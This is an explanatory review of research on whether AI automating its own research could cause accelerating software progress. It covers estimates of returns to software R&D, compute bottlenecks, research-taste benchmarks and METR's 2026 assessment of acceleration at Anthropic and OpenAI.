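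Returns to research can be very high even when research productivity falls 18-fold, as it did for Moore's law, which Thorstad cites as a prime example of such a decline. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, which is just over four doublings. In the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. That makes *r* about 5, far above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues report a similar figure for computing power per dollar. Chip research would still have to wait for factories.

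Thorstad's argument about duration is better. The kind of intelligence explosion he criticises has to continue while AI improves by several orders of magnitude, but *r* may fall as software approaches its limits. An estimate of *r* above 1 today would show only that progress would accelerate at first.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also applied the model to five kinds of software. The chess interval in the table is calculated from a standard error of 0.15, and the others are the ranges they report.

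| Software | Period | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The chess data are by far the best. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, and its developers publish how much stronger each version plays. Erdil and colleagues converted each gain in strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. They fitted a version of the model with random shocks and occasional jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to use a neural network.

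Here the link between effort and progress was statistically significant, unlike in the data for the whole economy. But developers may also have run more tests when progress looked promising, and the analysis doesn't correct for that. The fitted exponents are small (λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48), so the growth rate would change slowly after full automation, falling by a little less than half over ten doublings.

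Chess also shows that simply dividing the growth rates can give a very inaccurate estimate of *r*. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which would make *r* about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The division is valid only when growth has settled to a steady rate, and in the fitted model Stockfish's growth was still slowing.

For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. They measured research input by the number of people who published on the subject. With so little data, they started from a wide range of possible values, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and calculated how far a single observation should narrow it. The resulting intervals are valid only if the model is right, and one observation isn't enough to test the model.

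Only the interval for logic solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, lies entirely above 1. But the estimate of how fast these solvers improved is the crudest of the five. An earlier paper had concluded that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that the solvers' efficiency had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

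Several of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The model depends on how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. The computer vision figure measures how much computing power it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn by trial and error. So a value above 1 for either doesn't translate directly into acceleration.

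Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to chess because it has the best data, and concludes that the results are consistent with an explosion from software alone but not strong evidence for one. But computer vision is much closer to the AI that companies are now building, and its central estimate is on the other side of the threshold from the estimate for chess. Erdil and colleagues give no estimate for language models, but Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI in which *r* for language models was at least as high as for computer vision.

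### From 1.4 to 1.2

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to adjust the computer vision estimate to fit an automated AI company.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
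| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The fifth row adjusts for a source of easy progress that researchers would lose with a fixed stock of chips. Each time they got much larger computers, they could look for improvements that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ones. To estimate the effect of losing this, Davidson and Houlden compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months when the level of performance was held fixed. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied *r* by 9/16.

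The final value of *r* depends heavily on judgement. For the second row, evidence from small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by about 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With the other steps unchanged, *r* would have been almost exactly 1 if they had used 1.7, and 1.5 if they had used 2.5.

They give *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around their central value, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. Taken literally, that puts the chance of *r* above 1 at 58%. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. On the central estimate, progress speeds up at first but starts to slow once training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten, because *r* keeps falling as software approaches its limits. This partly supports Thorstad's point about duration, although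 that much improvement could still change what AI can do very substantially.

Later models often reduce all this to a single default value. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses 1.25, from Erdil and colleagues, as its return to software research, although it allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the parameters behind that value.

### What counts as research input?

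Most of these estimates are based on counts of people or papers. But AI companies increased their staff and their compute for experiments at the same time, and Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. If better hardware let researchers test ideas they couldn't test before, some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers was due to the hardware.

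*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses figures from AI labs in which staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. If only staff count as input, *r* is about 1.3. If compute also counts, with two thirds of the weight, *r* falls to just under 1. If compute were then held fixed, only a third of that return would remain, because labour has the other third of the weight. Analysts can't tell from these trends which value is right, because staff and compute rose together.

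Even when people are the right thing to count, it is often unclear which people to include. A study of chess engines could count the developers of the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Counting that group therefore gives a lower *r*, because the same progress is divided by faster growth in effort.

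### The 2026 estimate

The newest estimate is for AI companies themselves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year, so the combined research input has also tripled, whatever weight each is given. They assume that software efficiency has tripled every year too, which makes *r* equal to 1, exactly at the threshold.

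The result could easily have been different, because estimates of software progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If inputs triple every year, *r* is about 0.4 using the lowest estimate and about 2.1 using the highest. Researchers infer software progress from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, and their estimates change if some new methods save much more compute in large models than in small ones.

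Cunningham and colleagues then ask how much AI would have to improve research for progress to sustain itself. In Epoch AI's data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With *r* at 1, those points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%. They compare this with the gain between two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when the earlier model came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift. That works out to 9% per point, or a loop gain of about 0.6.

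Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and when labour speeds up, total research effort rises by less. Correcting for either would lower the 9%. But the 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing, so the latest value may be higher. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency really grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

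This estimate also relies on dividing growth rates, the method that gave nearly three times the fitted value for chess. The method works only if growth is steady, and the growth of AI research no longer is. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

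### An interval that includes 1

An estimate of *r* that is right only to within a factor of three leaves open whether progress speeds up or slows down. If no effort is duplicated, each doubling of efficiency takes nearly three times as long as the one before at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for *r*, and about 40% less time at the top. At the top of the range, if the first doubling took a month, the model would reach infinite efficiency in about two and a half months.

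The estimates still narrow the range of plausible returns. The interval for computer vision lies well above the value of about 0.3 for the American economy, which is evidence that software has higher returns than the economy at large. The chess estimate is evidence against returns as high as those for computer chips. Most of the central values lie between 0.8 and 1.6. If *r* is 1.2 and falls by a fifth when AI takes over the research, progress would slow instead of accelerating.

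## Do those returns still hold when AI does the research?

The estimates of *r* come from a period when people did the research and companies gave them more computing power almost every year. To apply such estimates to AI, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute into a single quantity called research effort. They assume that a unit of effort improves software by the same amount whatever mix of the three it contains. If that assumption is wrong, *r* for AI research could be higher or lower than *r* for human research.

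### More researchers or faster ones

For the chess engine Stockfish, λ (the exponent for duplicated effort) was 0.39, so a hundred times as many developers would have made progress only about six times as fast. People can't work a hundred times faster, so companies that wanted more research had to hire more people. An AI company can use more efficient software to run more copies of a model or, within limits, to run each copy faster. If every part of the research ran a hundred times faster, progress would be a hundred times faster too, because there would be no extra researchers duplicating each other's work. The return would then rise from λ/β to 1/β, or from 0.8 to 2.1 for Stockfish. This is an upper limit, since faster thinking doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

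Extra copies of a model may also waste less effort than extra people do. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that shared methods and results reduce how much work each contributor has to repeat, and AI systems can pass on complete records of their work almost instantly. But copies of the same model are likely to have the same ideas and overlook the same things.

The little evidence on this is discouraging about how much large numbers of AI copies would help. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, and a better agent might have kept making progress for longer.

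### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

Jones's model adds researchers together in common units, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

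Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of compute can do. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. An explosion requires the returns to both to exceed 1, so a high value of the usual *r*, which corresponds to the return to efficiency, is no longer enough.

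The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so requiring capability to exceed 1 as well seldom changes the result. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. But the model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments, which may be the tighter limit.

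### When labour grows and compute doesn't

Staff and compute grew together in the past, but automation would multiply the labour while the stock of chips hardly changed. The effect depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, because its researchers can't do much with the extra compute.

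The table shows how total research effort depends on σ in an automated company with a fixed amount of compute. The figures are multiples of the starting effort, and labour and compute start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

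If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. Progress can then accelerate indefinitely only if it would do so even with a fixed human staff, which almost nobody believes. If the elasticity is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the return is multiplied by labour's share. If that share is a third, *r* has to exceed 3. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can eventually replace compute, and the usual threshold of *r* = 1 applies.

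In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. Then they checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

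The first version of the economic model treats labour and raw compute as the inputs. Compute became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee, so the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest AI models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

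Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second version, this fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every company in every year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio also looks doubtful, since Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The first version depends on how they measured the price of compute. With a different measure, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

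If σ is just below 1, the bottleneck would have little effect for a long time. At σ = 0.9, a hundred times the labour still multiplies research effort by 7.5, and the ceiling is 512 times the original effort. Whether σ is above or below 1 matters for whether growth can continue without end, but for the first few years after automation, it matters more whether σ is near 1 or near zero.

### Can better judgement stand in for compute?

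In the second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu hold constant how much smaller than a full training run an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. If AI researchers learned more from small experiments than people do, the same chips would support a larger number of useful experiments and the ceiling would rise.

The forum post *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* takes this to its limit. It argues that a researcher with good enough taste, or judgement about what to try and how to interpret the results, would need no new experiments because existing ones would already contain all the necessary information. If each doubling of taste then took less time than the one before, taste alone could drive an explosion.

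In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this ability. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, which was the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

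Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A gain of that size would raise the ceiling in the table's first row from 2 to 4.6. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into a forecasting model, the probability of an explosion driven by taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, though they call this a naive extrapolation. The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

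One of their tests comes close to directly measuring how well thinking substitutes for experimental compute. They had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost by 53%. The model then used its experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no effect.

The tasks were easier than research at a leading company in one important way, because the researcher always had a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by at least half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, which the models rarely did.

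None of the 540 model submissions examined contained a component that was missing from the published literature. The human submissions didn't either, so a week or so of work on one chip may be too little to produce a new idea. Epoch AI's study of real work in November 2026 also found that models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't test the choice of problem, where AI seems weaker. Anthropic helped build a separate test, called TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Human researchers agree with the experts' preferred choice in an estimated 77% of cases. The best model originally tested agreed in 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. AI can therefore ease the compute bottleneck on well-defined problems, but people may still have to decide which problems should get the compute.

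### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Compute for the final training run may matter as much as compute for experiments. Some improvements save the same fraction of compute at every size, but scale-dependent ones save a larger fraction in larger runs. Their measured value therefore rises as companies buy more chips, even without new ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such effects by training small language models with old and new methods. They mainly compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better level. When they extrapolated these results to the size of leading models, the transformer's advantage grew to about 77-fold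 for 2017 and more than 350-fold for 2023.

The other large scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the progress from 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a log scale. The remaining improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. They estimate that algorithmic progress in those years made training less than 100 times more efficient for someone who trained only small models. The usual estimate is 22,000 times, based on models that kept getting larger.

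The measured speed of software progress depends on which models are used as the baseline, which is a problem for any estimate of *r*. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use only part of the network for each word, which roughly halves the compute needed at any size. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about double that of ordinary transformers.

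An automated company with a fixed stock of chips would lose the part of past progress that came from old ideas becoming more valuable. That lowers *r*, perhaps substantially. Davidson and Houlden had already cut their estimate from 3 to 1.7 for a related reason, that there would be no larger computers to explore. But Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with at most 29 million parameters, and got the figures for 2017 and 2023 by extending the curves to training runs many thousands of times larger. A small error in the estimated rate at which the LSTM improves with size would change those figures a great deal.

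Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers found methods that work well at large scale because growing companies needed them. Few people had a reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. AI systems doing research under such a limit might look for these methods and find more than the past record suggests, though nobody knows how many exist.

### How long does one trip round the loop take?

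In the usual growth model, each small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Under that assumption, software efficiency reaches infinity at a definite date if *r* stays above 1. Nobody expects that to happen, but the model's predictions for the period just before that date depend on the same assumption.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces this continuous process with separate trips around the feedback loop and treats the length of each trip as a separate variable. Suppose the first trip takes a year and every later trip takes half as long as the previous one. Infinitely many trips then fit into two years, and capability grows without limit in that time even if each trip adds the same small amount. But if every trip takes at least a month, at most 24 fit into two years, so the total growth is finite however much each trip adds.

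Ord proves that growth to a vertical asymptote needs both of these conditions:

- The lengths of all the trips add up to a finite time, so they must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough.
- The improvements add up to infinity, although each may be smaller than the last.

A high *r* can't make up for slow trips around the feedback loop. At the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for *r*, the continuous model reached infinity in about two and a half months, which is less time than a single large training run takes.

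But growth can still be fast when each new AI model takes months to build. Suppose *r* = 1.5, λ = 1 and β = 2/3, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. In the continuous model, efficiency becomes infinite after 14.5 months. If each new AI model instead takes three months to build and is used for research only once it is finished, efficiency stays finite but still grows about 250-fold in 15 months.

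The shortest trips around the loop take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software around a model. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change. The path he considers most likely for an explosion starts with steady growth at human speed. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the trips, settles at a much faster steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI approaches its limits.

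A measured *r* above 1 is therefore only limited evidence of an explosion. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look explosive, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Ord recommends that companies report how long each trip around the feedback loop takes, which past estimates of *r* leave out. He also notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even without an explosion.

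### Acceleration in only part of the work

AI won't improve every part of software equally, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a brief growth spurt. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the training compute, efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

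AI is likely to start by improving the parts that are easy to check. An estimate of *r* from the early months of automation could therefore be too high for the years that follow, even if the measurement was perfect.

In their July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list other reasons why an acceleration might not last. Companies could run short of data, or of compute for training, experiments or running AI researchers. AI could also become very good at research and development without improving as much at anything else. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming.

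### What an experiment would have to vary

The exponent β is the most likely to carry over from human research, because how quickly a field uses up its easy ideas depends more on the field than on who does the research. However, researchers measured part of β while training runs were growing, and that part may not hold when their size is fixed. There is much less reason to keep the human value of λ, because people could never work a hundred times faster. Estimates that counted only staff don't provide a value for the share of progress due to compute.

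Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the labour, however, would be a weak test of σ. Under the assumptions of the table above, twice the labour with the same compute multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. Ordinary differences between teams could easily hide this gap. With ten times the labour, the multipliers are 1.8 and 4.3, and with a hundred times they are 2 and 30. A company could not hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it can run far more AI agents. Companies are already adding AI labour, though not by random assignment.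 Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

A useful trial would give research teams the same compute for experiments but randomly assign each a normal, tenfold or hundredfold budget for AI agents. If the hundredfold teams made hardly more progress than the tenfold teams, either compute was the bottleneck or the extra agents were repeating one another's work. Giving some of the hundredfold teams more compute would show which. Another group could keep its training runs the same size for a year, to test whether software keeps improving without larger runs. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether better judgement is increasing the progress possible with the same compute, and how fast.

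## What has been measured since AI began to do much of the research?

So far the evidence comes from observing companies, not from experiments. During 2026 AI took over a growing share of the research at Anthropic, while the company also hired people, added chips and changed how it trained its models. Analysts can estimate how much faster the models improved, but these other changes make it much harder to work out how much of the speedup AI caused.

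### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic, estimates that the company's rate of improvement has about doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they worked only from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

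METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date most employees got access.

METR gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how much harder one benchmark is than another. If the hardest tasks are further above the rest than the statistical model assumes, the newest models have improved more than their scores suggest. With other assumptions about the spread of difficulty, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

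The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

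Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

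METR is fairly independent of Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's work.

The assessment also showed how much Anthropic's public statements can leave out. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and treated a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in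 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold in July.

### A single jump or a steeper trend?

A curve can look steeper because one unusually good model raised all the later scores. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos, the first of a line of models larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times as large. A company that suddenly spends much more on one training run gets some future progress early, but it can't repeat such a large increase every few months.

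With only the public models, it was reasonable to infer a jump at Mythos with the same trend before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump could still account for part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and this also matched the data quite well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the months before late 2025, which would make any comparison with those months exaggerate the acceleration. The published scores therefore support a lasting increase more than a jump alone, but they aren't enough to tell whether the lasting increase is 60% or 90%.

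### More chips, more people or more AI?

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic began to scale up its training runs more quickly. Growth in the compute that researchers use to test ideas could still be a cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second kind of compute matters a great deal. If AI lets researchers produce three times as many ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

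software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, tripling the rate of software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if compute stays on its old path, but only three times as much if compute also triples relative to that path. Allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

Those chips could count as an effect of AI, since Anthropic might not have wanted them without AI researchers to use them. But the part of the acceleration that came from research compute will be harder to repeat than the part that came from AI labour. A company can double its AI labour by releasing a better model internally, but it has to buy more chips and wait for delivery to double its compute.

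Hiring is another possible explanation for the speed-up, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now try far more of them. METR also heard of "signs of life" in autonomous work on model training, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts by itself. If METR is right about the 80%, most of the effect so far has come from AI helping people.

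### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress had sped up by a similar amount once before, when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies trained these models with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models.

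Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the later scores. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the test could not establish whether progress had moved to a faster steady rate or was still speeding up.

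The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The difference may be due to chance, because there were few early WeirdML results, or progress may have accelerated mainly on the kind of task that companies train for.

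In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses the acceleration of 2024 to question METR's account of Anthropic. That acceleration happened mostly at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's trend did not steepen until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor. Each company sped up once, which is different from the world's best models speeding up twice and ending up improving four times as fast as at first. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

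A late benefit from reinforcement learning is the best alternative to a feedback effect, because it explains both the size and timing of the change. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. The disagreement is about what sustained the pace in 2026. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, so its staff presumably found this explanation insufficient. Without the redacted evidence, we can't tell how strong their reasons were.

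Anthropic may also have begun to train its models on tasks that closely resemble the tests, which would make AECI rise faster without an equal gain in useful ability. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. Some of the redacted evidence came from inside the research process and might help to rule out such training, but the public AECI scores can't.

### What happened at OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

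If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, it should also be having some effect at other companies with similar models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. This measurement avoids two of the problems with AECI. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), and a company can't improve it by teaching a model the format of a particular exam.

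OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

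The factor of seven is so large partly because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen by roughly 0.05 a year on average, and the recent rate is about three times that.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a new model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human ideas and also use computing power that it had not previously been able to exploit. Two or three large training runs in quick succession would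 produce the steep part of the curve. If this is right, the decline in loss should slow once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is responsible, the fast decline could continue.

The measurement may also have problems. OpenAI used little test data, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Models differ in how they divide text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the published figures may not account for OpenAI's switch to a new method with GPT-4o. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Comparing the two companies' levels of loss would therefore be misleading, though each company can still follow its own trend.

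OpenAI's overall capabilities did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers tentatively proposed on 5 December that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem. A new model might predict text much better than an old one but gain less from long reasoning, so benchmark scores would still rise at the usual pace. Until someone confirms this, OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining sped up, but only weak evidence that AI progress as a whole did.

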